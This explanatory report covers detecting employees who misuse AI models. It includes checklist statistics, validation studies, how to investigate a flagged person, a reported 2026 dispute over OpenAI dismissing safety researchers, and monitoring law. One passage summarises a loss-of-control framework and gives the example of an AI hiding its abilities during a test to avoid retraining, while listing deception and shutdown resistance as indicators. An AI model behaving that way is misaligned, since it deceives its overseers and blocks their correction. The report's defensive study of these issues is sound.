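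Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent within each group, meaning that one sign doesn't make another more likely among misusers or among everyone else. If two signs overlap, the second needs a new ratio that compares only people who already show the first. That ratio would be 1 for the calendar entries, because they always follow from the questions. If the overlap were only partial and the ratio were 2, the probability would be about 3.1%.

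When investigators look for a sign and don't find it, that is also evidence, so a checklist that records only the signs they find will make people look guiltier than they are. Suppose 40% of misusers and 10% of other employees ask for access to a folder they don't need, which is where the ratio of 4 comes from. Then 60% of misusers and 90% of others don't ask, so not asking has a ratio of 60 / 90, or about 0.67. If Victor had asked about the meetings but hadn't asked for access to the folder, the probability of misuse would be about 0.3%.

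These results depend heavily on the starting odds that an employee is misusing the assistant, which no AI company can know with any confidence. If ten of the 2,500 employees were misusing it instead of one, the probability that an employee showing all three signs was misusing it would be about 45%, treating the signs as independent.

The likelihood ratios are uncertain as well. Each one divides how common a sign is among misusers by how common it is among innocent employees, and a company can measure the second rate. Nearly all employees are innocent, so the share of all staff who show the sign is a close estimate of that rate. For example, the company could use its own logs to count how many billing analysts ask about outsiders' meetings in a normal week. It has to estimate the rate among misusers from past cases or red-team exercises, or guess.

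If the company has to ask people for estimates, the way it phrases the question can affect the answers. The two personnel specialists who worked on the psychosocial model first estimated the probability that an employee would show each sign, and their answers seemed too high. The researchers then asked them how many cases they would see in a year among about 4,000 employees, which appeared to produce better estimates. The 0-to-100 ratings in the SOFIT study can't replace these estimates, because they measure how concerned an expert is about a sign rather than how common it is in either group.

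### Thresholds and responses

The right threshold depends on what will happen to the people above it. If a company can estimate the probability that someone is a misuser, it should respond when that probability is greater than:

**C / (C + B)**

Here C is the harm the response does if the person is innocent, and B is the harm it prevents if the person is a misuser. Suppose having an analyst read Victor's questions would do 1 unit of harm if Victor were innocent and prevent 49 units if he were a misuser. The threshold is then 1 / 50, or 2%. Suspending him might do 49 units of harm if he were innocent. If it prevented the same 49 units if he were a misuser, the threshold would rise to 50%.

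At 7%, the analyst would read Victor's questions but nobody would suspend him. At the corrected figure of 1.6%, the analyst wouldn't read them, so the double counting alone would have led to an intrusion on his privacy. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but writing down rough figures forces the company to decide how much it values an employee's privacy and reputation before it has a particular employee in mind.

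A weighted score isn't a probability, so the team needs another basis for setting its threshold. They could run the checklist on last month's records and count how many people each possible threshold would flag. If the analysts can read 20 people's logs a week, a threshold that flags 200 is too low. The team would need a separate test to find out how many of the flagged people are misusers.

Points also need to expire, or a long-serving employee will gradually collect enough to be flagged. Greitzer reports that experts' concern about a sign tended to fade slowly over the months, though less often for personal traits than for other signs. A company might let the points for Victor's questions expire after 90 days, but a patient misuser could then avoid being flagged by spreading his questions over a year.

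*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, adapts a Cold War method for linking signs to responses. Intelligence analysts used the method, called "indications and warning", to anticipate threats such as missile launches. The paper applies it to AI systems that escape human control, so its signs, which include deception and resistance to being shut down, are no use for finding someone like Victor. The way it organises the signs is more widely useful.

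In their terms, an indicator is something to watch for and an indication is evidence that it is happening. The item about outsiders' meetings is an indicator, and the entries in Victor's log are an indication. Keeping the two separate encourages a company to write its list before it suspects anyone, so that staff don't invent items to fit someone they already distrust. Indications can then trigger actions the company has already planned.

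Tkeshelashvili and colleagues set out warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental loss of control. One condition listed under level 4 is that three or more of their seven indicators appear in a single case. This rule could count a single action more than once. For example, an AI system that hid its abilities during a test to avoid being retrained might count as scheming, deception and self-preservation.

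The framework is based on four closed-door discussions between April and October 2025, interviews with researchers and engineers, and two simulated crises. It credits 12 contributors by name but includes no measure of how far the participants agreed. It is therefore a better guide to structure than to where to set thresholds.

For the meeting-mapping scenario, the company could plan three responses. When someone shows one weak sign, the software records it and deletes the record after 90 days. When someone passes the lower threshold, an analyst reads the questions and checks the project's list of helpers. If the analyst finds no work-related reason for the questions, a second person who doesn't know the employee decides whether to open an investigation.

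The company could also prevent the assistant from revealing details of merger meetings to people outside the project. That would stop Victor without anyone having to judge whether he was guilty, and it would barely inconvenience his innocent colleagues.

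## Testing whether the checklist works

A checklist can judge most employees correctly and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Suppose an AI company has 5,000 staff, two of whom are misusing its models. Its checklist has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so on average it flags 1.8 of the two misusers. It also flags 5% of the 4,998 innocent employees, which is about 250 people. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are in fact misusers, is therefore:

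**1.8 / (1.8 + 249.9) = 0.7%**

The checklist flags about 252 people, and fewer than two of them have done anything wrong. Making it more sensitive would hardly help, since catching both misusers every time would raise the positive predictive value only to 0.8%. A specificity of 99.9% would raise that value to about 26%, because the checklist would then flag only five innocent people.

Few checklists are that specific, so the company might add a second check. Suppose an analyst reviews the work of everyone the checklist flags, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The table shows the average number of people at each stage.

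| Group | Misusers | Innocent people | Share who are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2 | 4,998 | 0.04% |
| Flagged by the checklist | 1.8 | 250 | 0.7% |
| Flagged by both, if their errors are independent | 1.44 | 5 | 22% |
| Flagged by both, if their false alarms overlap completely | 1.44 | 100 | 1.4% |

If the two checks make errors independently, the review raises the positive predictive value to about 22%, but it also clears some real misusers. Together, the checks catch 72% of misusers (0.9 × 0.8), so the company misses 28% instead of 10%.

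As with the signs on the checklist, the checklist's errors and the analyst's have to be independent among misusers and among innocent people, which is often unrealistic. A safety tester whom the checklist flags for asking about weapons will probably also worry an analyst who reads the same questions. In the worst case, all 100 innocent people whom the analyst would wrongly suspect are among the 250 whom the checklist flags, and the review achieves very little. The analyst can reduce the overlap by using different evidence, such as a record of approved tests.

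Flynt (2026) saw this kind of overlap in *OrgForge-IT*, where he had ten language models look for insiders in a simulated company. The simulated attacker phoned an employee named Chris and then logged in to his account. Eight models flagged Chris during screening and again in their final verdict, where they treated the strange login as evidence against him. The other two cleared him because he had been working normally on his usual devices that day.

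### Signs without a baseline

Signs drawn only from known cases tend to have poor specificity, because nobody has checked how common they are among innocent people. MITRE argues that most people who work on insider threats think they are using indicators when they are using behaviours from past cases. It warns that relying on single cases means looking for the last insider again and failing to find the next one. MITRE calls a pattern that recurs across many cases a characteristic. A characteristic becomes an indicator only if researchers compare it with the wider workforce and find that it distinguishes offenders from everyone else.

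Heavy drinking is one of MITRE's examples. Suppose 20% of known misusers drank heavily, compared with 15% of ordinary employees. In the company of 5,000, flagging heavy drinkers would pick out about 750 innocent people and, on average, 0.4 misusers. Misusers would make up 0.05% of the people flagged, barely more than the 0.04% in the company as a whole.

The baseline also has to come from people who do similar work. MITRE points out that employees who send data to a competitor use many of the same methods as those who send it to clients.

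Noever (2019), in *Classifier Suites for Insider Threat Detection*, tested popular warning signs on simulated records of 1,000 employees over 18 months. The data let him measure six of the 25 indicators on a list from the consultancy Deloitte. For each, he checked the 100 highest-scoring employee-months, assuming that security staff couldn't follow up more. Denied access requests did best, but 84% of the accusations based on them were false. For four of the six indicators, including collecting large numbers of files, every accusation was false. Some of these errors may be due to the simulation or to crude measurement. For example, Noever used the mood of the websites people visited as a stand-in for unusual social media activity.

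### Agreement and matched comparisons

The cheapest test is agreement between two raters, which the company may already have used to check the wording of single items. For a whole checklist, simple agreement is misleading because flags are rare. Two analysts who each flagged 50 of the 5,000 staff at random would agree about 98% of the time, because both would leave almost everyone alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

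**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

The two random analysts would score about 0, and analysts who always agreed would score 1.

Even a high score shows only that people understand the items in the same way. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, a 2013 IEEE workshop paper by Greitzer and Ferryman, discusses comparison with expert judgement as a fallback when real cases are too rare to test against. Agreement between people and a language model is similarly limited as evidence. *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025) reports that human and language-model ratings of the mood of job reviews differed widely for only 5 of 385 reviews. That suggests the model rates mood much as people do, but not that someone who writes an angry review is likely to harm an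 employer.

A company can test whether a warning sign separates misusers from other people by comparing known misusers with innocent colleagues who had the same job, access and length of service. The people checking for the sign shouldn't know who the misusers are, and they should see only records from before the misuse was discovered, so that they don't see what the investigation found.

This design can estimate a likelihood ratio, but the estimate is unstable when there are few cases. Suppose three of six misusers showed a sign and so did one of 24 matched colleagues. The sign would be 12 times as common among misusers. If one more colleague had shown it, the ratio would drop to 6. The design can't give a positive predictive value, because one in five people in the sample is a misuser, compared with one in 2,500 in the company.

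### Red-team exercises

Companies lack known misusers to test a checklist on, so in a red-team exercise people act as misusers. The organisers know who the actors are and can count how many the checklist flags, but there are usually few of them. If the checklist flagged nine out of ten, its true sensitivity (the share of misusers it flags) could plausibly be from about 55% to nearly 100%, even if the actors behaved exactly like real misusers. Specificity (the share of innocent employees it leaves unflagged) is much easier to measure, because there are thousands of innocent employees. If the checklist left 95% of them unflagged, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point.

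A cheaper version, called injection testing, adds material from known offenders to ordinary data. Greitzer and Ferryman describe a program that inferred personality from the words people used. The researchers had emails from 167 people but didn't know whether any of them posed a risk, so they added writing by six notorious people, including the CIA traitor Aldrich Ames, the eighteenth-century general Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler. Those six had the highest neuroticism scores in the set.

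The program may have produced this result simply because Arnold didn't write like an office worker. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge obvious differences in format and era. The sample from one of the six, the Russian agent Anna Chapman, was only 82 words long. Any staged test can go wrong in this way if the added records differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to misuse.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues (2013), describes a more realistic test. The researchers had two months of computer records from about 5,500 people at an unnamed business, with roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. An independent red team added staged misuse to the records of real users whose normal activity suited the scenario. In the main scenario, three colleagues plotted to steal intellectual property and start a company.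 The researchers learned who the staged insiders were only after producing their results.

The study's best method reached an AUC of 0.979. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious day will rank above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Staged misuse was 65 times as common among the 50 highest-ranked days as in the data overall (a lift of 65). Since it made up about 0.08% of all days, it made up about 5% of those 50, or two or three days.

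A high AUC doesn't guarantee that analysts will find much misuse. In the September data, a general anomaly detector had an AUC of 0.970, while a detector built to find a plot led by an ambitious employee had an AUC of 0.806. Yet the 500 days that the general detector ranked highest included three days of staged misuse, compared with 43 in the plot detector's top 500. AUC measures the whole ranking, including thousands of days that nobody will read, so a company should count how many misusers appear among the cases its analysts have time to review.

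The plot detector benefited because its scenario closely resembled the red team's, although the researchers hadn't known the red team's plan. A detector that looked at web use did badly because the red team had staged little activity on the web. A company could therefore reject a useful warning sign or keep a useless one because of the script its actors followed.

One finding is evidence against short checklists. Senator and colleagues measured 83 features of each person's day. When they dropped the 29 that varied least, which had looked uninformative, the general detector's AUC fell from 0.970 to 0.793. They concluded that analysts who concentrate on a few apparently strong signs will probably miss important combinations of weak ones. They also said their system was not yet ready for deployment.

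### Trials on live data

In a live trial, a company runs the checklist on its real records and sees whom it flags. This shows how many alerts staff would have to handle, which invented cases can't. It rarely shows how many misusers the checklist misses, or whether an alert about someone with no known misuse is a false alarm.

*Validating an insider threat detection system* reports a test on a confirmed case, which researchers rarely have. Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran their software on file-access records from a multinational technology company with 16,000 employees. One employee had admitted to malicious activity in September and October 2014, and the company had prosecuted. To protect privacy, the head of security controlled the records and gave the researchers only summary statistics and details of the alerts about the known insider.

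The researchers began with records from December, when the insider was no longer active. Their software raised about 4,000 alerts. After they added new measures, such as how many files a person opened for the first time, the total fell to about 2,700, and the number of most severe alerts fell from about 1,000 to 297. That left fewer alerts to review, but a month without known misuse can't show whether the changes also made the software worse at catching misusers.

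They then ran the software on the September and October records. It produced 129,797 alerts about 4,129 people, or roughly a quarter of the staff. The insider was among them, but the alerts about this person had only the second-highest severity. An analyst reading the alerts in order of severity would have had to read 42,420 others first.

The insider did stand out in another way, by setting off all 12 types of alert on a single day, 29 September. People with alerts averaged about 0.5 alerts a day, and no other employee had set off so many types in so short a time. Agrafiotis and colleagues took this as a significant indication of malicious activity.

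However, the researchers picked out the pattern after they knew who the insider was. With 12 alert types, several severity levels and two months of data, there are many ways one person could turn out to be unusual. The alerts also overlapped, since a single burst of downloads could trigger separate alerts for one type of file activity, for total activity and for a departure from the person's own habits. "Investigate anyone who sets off every alert in one day" is a reasonable rule to try next, but they would have to test it on a different insider.

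Companies planning a live trial should also decide beforehand how to handle the alerts. Agrafiotis and colleagues note that some organisations may have a legal duty to follow up any alert, even during a trial, and may therefore refuse to share detailed results.

### The people nobody flagged

To learn how many misusers a checklist misses, someone has to look at people it didn't flag. Greitzer and Ferryman propose mixing flagged employees with a random selection of unflagged ones and sending the list to a panel of experts in random order. The panel marks the people it considers worth investigating. The Enrichment Ratio compares the results for the two groups:

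**Enrichment Ratio = (m₁ / N₁) / (m₂ / N₂)**

N₁ is the number of flagged people on the list, and m₁ is how many of them the panel marks. N₂ and m₂ are the same figures for unflagged people. In the paper's invented example, the panel marks 24 of 50 flagged people and 1 of 50 unflagged people, which gives a ratio of 24. If the panel had marked one more unflagged person, that single judgement would have halved the ratio to 12.

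In the company of 5,000, an all-knowing panel would on average find 1.8 misusers among the 251.7 people whom the checklist flags and 0.2 among the 4,748.3 whom it doesn't:

**(1.8 / 251.7) / (0.2 / 4,748.3) ≈ 170**

A flagged employee is about 170 times as likely to be a misuser as an unflagged one, although more than 99% of flagged employees are innocent. A vendor could truthfully advertise the ratio without mentioning the false alarms.

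Greitzer and Ferryman interpret the ratio as a saving in labour. They say that with a ratio of 24, analysts without the tool would have to examine 24 times as many people to find the same number of suspects. That overstates the saving when a checklist catches most of the misusers. Analysts without a checklist would be choosing from all 5,000 employees, not just those it would have left unflagged. Flagged people are only about 18 times as likely to be misusers as employees in general (0.7% compared with 0.04%), so the checklist would reduce the work by a factor of about 18.

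A real company could not measure the 170, because it would hardly ever find the missed misusers. If it thoroughly investigated 500 unflagged employees chosen at random, it would have about a 2% chance of finding a misuser. Finding none would still be consistent with a misuse rate of up to about 0.6%, or 28 people among all unflagged employees. Greitzer and Ferryman show that even very large organisations face this problem. If 10 of 100,000 people were persons of interest, a random sample of 10,000 would contain none of them 37% of the time.

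Such investigations also intrude on people nobody has reason to suspect. A less invasive approach is to wait and see who is later caught, and Greitzer and Ferryman recommend collecting data for at least 12 months. But this approach overlooks misuse that nobody discovers. Its results are also hard to interpret if managers act on the alerts. For example, a manager might settle a flagged employee's grievance. If the employee then never misuses the AI systems, the alert will count as a false alarm even though it may have prevented harm.

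### Accuracy on synthetic data

Because real cases are so scarce, many researchers use synthetic data about simulated employees and insiders. The best-known collection is the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University. Noever ran 88 machine-learning algorithms on a version in which about 7% of 1,000 employees were malicious at some point. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, performed best, with more than 98% accuracy.

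Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor measure when misuse is rare. In the company of 5,000, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.96% accurate. The checklist, which usually catches both misusers, would be only 95% accurate.

Noever rebalanced the data so that innocent employees, people who had left and three types of malicious insider each made up a fifth of the cases. His figure therefore couldn't have come from calling everyone innocent, which would have been wrong four times out of five. But the rebalancing also made innocent people far scarcer than they would be in a real company, so false alarms seemed less of a problem. His best algorithm had error rates of about 1%. With 5,000 staff, a false-alarm rate of 1% would put about 50 innocent people under suspicion in each round of checks. Rebalancing by copying rare cases also inflates the score if copies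 of the same case end up in both the training data and the test data.

*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports false alarms, which are more informative. On the CERT data, a simple system of rules and thresholds raised about 80 false alarms a day, and a system that combined several kinds of evidence raised about six. Another method raised fewer than one every two days but caught almost nobody, so a low number of false alarms isn't enough either. The paper wrongly describes CERT as real company data.

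Simulated employees may be too predictable. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google staff, argues that real workers behave in more varied ways than CERT's random sampling can reproduce. Tests on CERT may therefore underestimate false alarms. *Chimera* (2025) tried to make a simulation more lifelike by having language models play the employees. According to Flynt, existing detectors had average F1 scores of 0.99 on CERT and 0.83 on the Chimera data. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

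### Language models as detectors

Some researchers now give the logs to a language model and ask it to find the insider. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested two models on 385 simulated log entries, four of which were malicious. Both models found all four in each of three runs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also flagged 35 to 42 innocent entries per run, and GPT-4o flagged 165 to 174. The share of flagged entries that were malicious (the positive predictive value) averaged about 9% for Claude and 2% for GPT-4o.

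Even these figures probably overstate how well detection would work in a real company. Sonnet had generated the log entries, which may have made the malicious ones easier for it to recognise. One entry in 96 was malicious, a far higher share than any company should expect. The false alarm rate also applies to single entries, and a real employee can generate hundreds a day, so a model that wrongly flagged 10% of them would soon flag every employee.

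Flynt's test was harder and used newer models. His simulated company ran for 51 days, and the models had to connect events from different days and different people's accounts. For example, one insider copied files, compressed them and moved them out on separate days. Eight of the ten models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, got the same F1 score of 0.80 for their final verdicts. But those two differed widely in how often they raised false alarms. When Flynt showed them records from before any misuse began, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees and Llama flagged 39.

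The two best models, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, identified both deliberate insiders and accused nobody else, though they too had flagged one innocent employee in the early records. One in 48 is about 2%, or about 100 people in a company of 5,000. The true rate could be as high as 11%, because 48 people is a small sample. Two deliberate insiders in one simulated company are also too few to establish any model's sensitivity.

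Language models can also explain their alerts, which might help investigators, but these explanations need testing too. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examined detectors trained on CERT data. For one small model, the researchers repeated a test that had supported their hypothesis, using three different random seeds (numbers that determine a program's random choices). The result held up in only one of the three repeats. Investigators should therefore check the underlying records before relying on a model's explanation.

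### A test inside an AI developer

Google's test of Facade is probably the closest public evidence on insiders at an AI company. Facade has monitored access to documents, data tables and internal websites at Google since 2018. It represents each employee by the people they work with, such as those they meet or whose code they review, and each file by the people who have recently opened it. Neural networks turn each description into a list of numbers, and the distance between the lists measures how unusual the access is. Facade learns from ordinary activity and artificial mismatches between employees and files, so it needs no examples of real attacks.

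Fifteen Google employees volunteered to act as insiders for two weeks. They used their normal access to look for sensitive information outside their own work. One of the four targets was AI research, including unpublished papers, source code and model weights. The volunteers chose their own methods, which kept the test fairly independent of the people who built Facade.

Kantchelian and colleagues then calculated that if analysts had investigated the ten highest-ranked people each day, they would have reached three or four of the 15 volunteers. That is a good result for so few investigations in a company with more than 100,000 employees, but the analysts would still have missed at least 11 volunteers. Over two weeks, they would have carried out at most 140 investigations, nearly all of people who weren't in the exercise. The calculation also optimistically assumes that an analyst always recognises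 a misuser.

Kantchelian and colleagues also tested what happens when the data used to train Facade already contains misuse. They added the volunteers' actions to the training data and labelled them as normal. Facade could still detect some of the staged activity when each action appeared up to four times, but it did worse than chance when each appeared 256 times.

Facade can't detect a malicious action that looks the same as a person's everyday work, and Google says it relies on other defences to catch those actions. That leaves a serious gap in detecting safety testers who misuse the models they test. The researchers also say that Facade doesn't apply to AI agents, which have no colleagues in the usual sense.

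The Google test therefore supports one method of finding people who look through files unrelated to their work. Neither it nor the other studies above validate a checklist for finding people who misuse a frontier model. Companies may have tested such checklists privately. A public test could follow Google's design, with volunteers asking a restricted model for help that their work doesn't require. The innocent employees would have to include safety testers who make dangerous requests every day.

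## Investigating a flagged person

Most alerts concern innocent people, so an investigation must be able to clear someone as readily as implicate them. In a hypothetical case, the checklist flags Nora, a safety tester at an AI company, because her account sent a helpful-only model 60 questions about flaws in one bank's payment software on a Saturday night. The investigator doesn't yet know whether Nora typed the questions, let alone why.

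### From the alert to a decision

The investigator starts by copying the relevant records to a place that Nora and her team can't edit. The company may delete some logs automatically after a few weeks, and a suspect with administrator rights could delete others. The copy should include records that might clear Nora, such as test plans and messages from her manager. The investigator should also record who opens the copy and when, in case anyone later disputes the evidence.

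Before reading further, the investigator writes down all the innocent explanations she can think of, because they are harder to take seriously after an hour of reading questions about robbing a bank. She then notes what she would expect to find in the records if each one were true.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Nora was running an approved test | A plan that names the bank's software, dated before Saturday |
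| An AI agent repeated an old test under her account | Evenly spaced requests that match an earlier script |
| A colleague used her account | A login from another machine, or her badge in use elsewhere |
| The bank asked for help with a flaw | A message from the bank or the sales team |
| Nora was misusing the model | No plan or results on file, and later questions about avoiding the bank's detection systems |

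The investigator checks the least private records first. Finding a test plan takes five minutes and reveals nothing about Nora's personal life, while reading her messages could reveal a great deal. If the plan covers the questions, the investigator can close the case without opening the messages.

As few people as possible should know about the case. Rumours can persist after an investigation clears someone, and colleagues who have heard them may start to remember ordinary behaviour as strange. The investigator can often ask a general question, such as which tests ran last weekend, without naming Nora. An investigator who needs advice from someone who understands the work shouldn't ask a manager who has quarrelled with Nora or might be involved.

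The company then chooses the mildest response that would limit the harm. It could ask Nora for an explanation, require a second person to approve her use of the model, or suspend her access to it. Suspending her from work or dismissing her would need much stronger evidence. Asking her early is fair, but it can also warn someone who is misusing the model. Google questioned Linwei Ding before it had searched his earlier file transfers, and he then copied the stolen files to his own computer. If the possible harm is serious and could continue, the company should restrict access just before the conversation and restore it promptly if it confirms her explanation.

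Finally, the investigator should record what she knew, which explanations she ruled out and why she chose the response, even for cases she closes. Otherwise, the next person to see an alert about Nora may hold an already explained event against her.

### How confirmation bias enters

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. In a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. Many proposed only sets that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12, and then announced a wrong rule. The real rule was any three rising numbers, which they could have discovered by trying a set they expected to fail.

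An investigator who suspects Nora might likewise check whether she works at night, has complained about her pay or knows people at a rival company. Suppose the investigator searches ten such sources, and an innocent employee has a 20% chance of showing something suspicious in each. If the sources are independent, the chance of finding at least one suspicious item about an innocent person is:

**1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%**

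If each source had a 30% chance of turning up something suspicious on a misuser, the investigator would find at least one suspicious item for about 97% of misusers, compared with 89% of innocent people. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 (97 / 89), so a suspicious item in the file is almost worthless as evidence. A manager who saw the item without knowing how many sources the investigator had searched would think it meant more.

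The test plan is a better check because it can count for or against Nora. Suppose 90% of innocent testers and 10% of misusers would have a plan covering their questions. If the investigator initially put the chance of misuse at 5%, a missing plan would raise it to about 32%, and a valid plan would lower it to about 0.6%. A colleague could also be assigned to review the file and argue that Nora is innocent, which would make it harder to skip checks that might clear her.

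### Evidence on a mild response

A warning email can be enough in some settings. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened, without permission, the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them on the night of the access and, for comparison, did not email the other 225. The email told recipients that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violates privacy. Nobody faced discipline until the trial ended.

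Of the 219 people who received the email, 4 (2%) opened a record without authorisation again, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who did not receive it. Those 90 people did so 326 more times in total. In 313 of those incidents they opened the same patient's record as before, as did the people in all four repeat incidents in the warned group. Many of these employees were evidently interested in one particular person rather than browsing at random.

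A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the paper describes the trial inconsistently. Its title describes the trial as nonrandomised, but according to its text, the centre selected the warned staff at random. The methods section also describes a statistical test of hospitals' Medicaid costs, apparently left over from another study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, a company that sells monitoring software to hospitals. The trial also counted only the repeat access that the monitoring system detected, so a warned employee who asked a colleague to look up the record might have escaped notice.

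The result probably applies best to curious employees at an AI company, such as a billing analyst who opens a helpful-only model to see what it will say. Someone who plans to sell software flaws has more to gain, and an email would tell him that the company is watching. He might stop, or he might delete evidence or switch to a colleague's account. Even if he stopped, his first session could already have produced a working attack. No comparable trial at an AI company appears to be public.

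The trial also can't show how an innocent person reacts to a warning, because the centre later confirmed that all 444 people had broken the rules. An AI company's checklist would flag many people who had followed the rules. The company's email could therefore ask what task the requests were for, and Nora could reply with her test plan.

Heavier monitoring may weaken the effect of threatened punishment. In a survey at one Taiwanese medical centre, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* found that certainty of punishment increased the intention to comply less among staff who perceived more computer monitoring. Monitoring may already have deterred these staff, or they may have resented it. The study measured intentions rather than behaviour. It recommends monitoring as unintrusively as possible.

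### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. The dispute is about how they handled information, and OpenAI has not publicly accused them of misusing an AI system. The case shows that talking to outsiders and sharing documents can be consistent with either a breach or authorised safety work.

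Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the investigation. OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after the news site The Information claimed on 1 September that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Balesni says investigators named the researcher as Ryan Greenblatt. Security staff asked all three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with him.

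OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a 9 October statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described publicly. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes and generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

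The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they had followed the norms of the time and were not the source of The Information's article. Greenblatt also denied being the source. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with it. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason for his firing was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details.

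Balesni was working on a proposal for AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says the three were fired because they put safety above OpenAI's near-term interests.

Wang says she was told her offence was repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her, the executive had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

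The table gives two possible readings of each reported fact. The readings in the second column are not all allegations that OpenAI has made.

| Reported fact | Reading as a breach | Reading as authorised work | Record that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with Greenblatt | A route for passing on secrets | Part of METR's investigation and the work on readable reasoning | Written permission and its limits |
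| Disappearing messages on Signal | Hiding what they had shared | Ordinary security practice, as Korbak claims | The messaging policy at the time |
| A shared proposal | It revealed model designs | Balesni had removed the secrets | The exact version he sent |
| Access to an executive's email | Reading messages without a work reason | Delegated access that IT failed to remove | IT requests and the mailbox log |

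Neither side appears to have published the records in the last column, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. An earlier case raised a similar question. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he described as a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers.

Written rules would make such cases easier to judge. According to the Journal report, Anthropic has told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures. An investigator could check an employee's messages against those categories. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were already clear.

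According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November, but no reply appears to be public.

OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors three days after that deadline. Mowshowitz reports that all three researchers saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access. The agreements do specify some of what outsiders may reveal. For example, Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

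### What a false alarm costs

An innocent employee who loses her job may also lose unvested shares and a reputation that is hard to rebuild in a field where most senior people know each other. The company loses someone it may struggle to replace. Even an investigation that clears an employee can damage trust if she learns that colleagues have read her messages. A harsh response can also create the kind of grievance described in the critical-path model.

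Other staff also draw conclusions from how a flagged person is treated. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and no survey appears to have measured how common that fear is. But if it is widespread, the company could lose useful warnings. Constantin reports that, according to the lawmakers, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing.

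A company can't easily repair this damage with a public statement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, argues that OpenAI would claim to support open discussion whether or not it did, so the claim is weak evidence. He thinks clear rules on working with outside groups would be an early test of its sincerity. He also accepts that a company with good reasons for a dismissal may have legal and ethical grounds not to publish them. An independent reviewer who could see the file in confidence would avoid that problem, if staff trusted the reviewer.

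### Monitoring and whistleblower law

US federal law restricts the interception of communications but generally allows employers to monitor their own systems if staff have consented, often through a written policy. Some states add requirements. For example, New York employers must tell new staff in writing that they monitor email, phone or internet use. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts and messages unless they reasonably believe the material is relevant to a misconduct investigation. Federal labour law also protects many employees who discuss their working conditions with each other, so a company can't safely treat every critical group chat as evidence of a plot.

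The European Union has stricter rules. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a lawful reason to monitor staff, must normally tell them about it, and may collect only what the purpose requires. Consent is rarely enough, because an employee can't freely refuse an employer. Member states can add stricter rules, and in Germany a works council, which represents employees, has a say over technology that monitors them. An AI company with offices in San Francisco and Munich may therefore be unable to use the same checklist in both.

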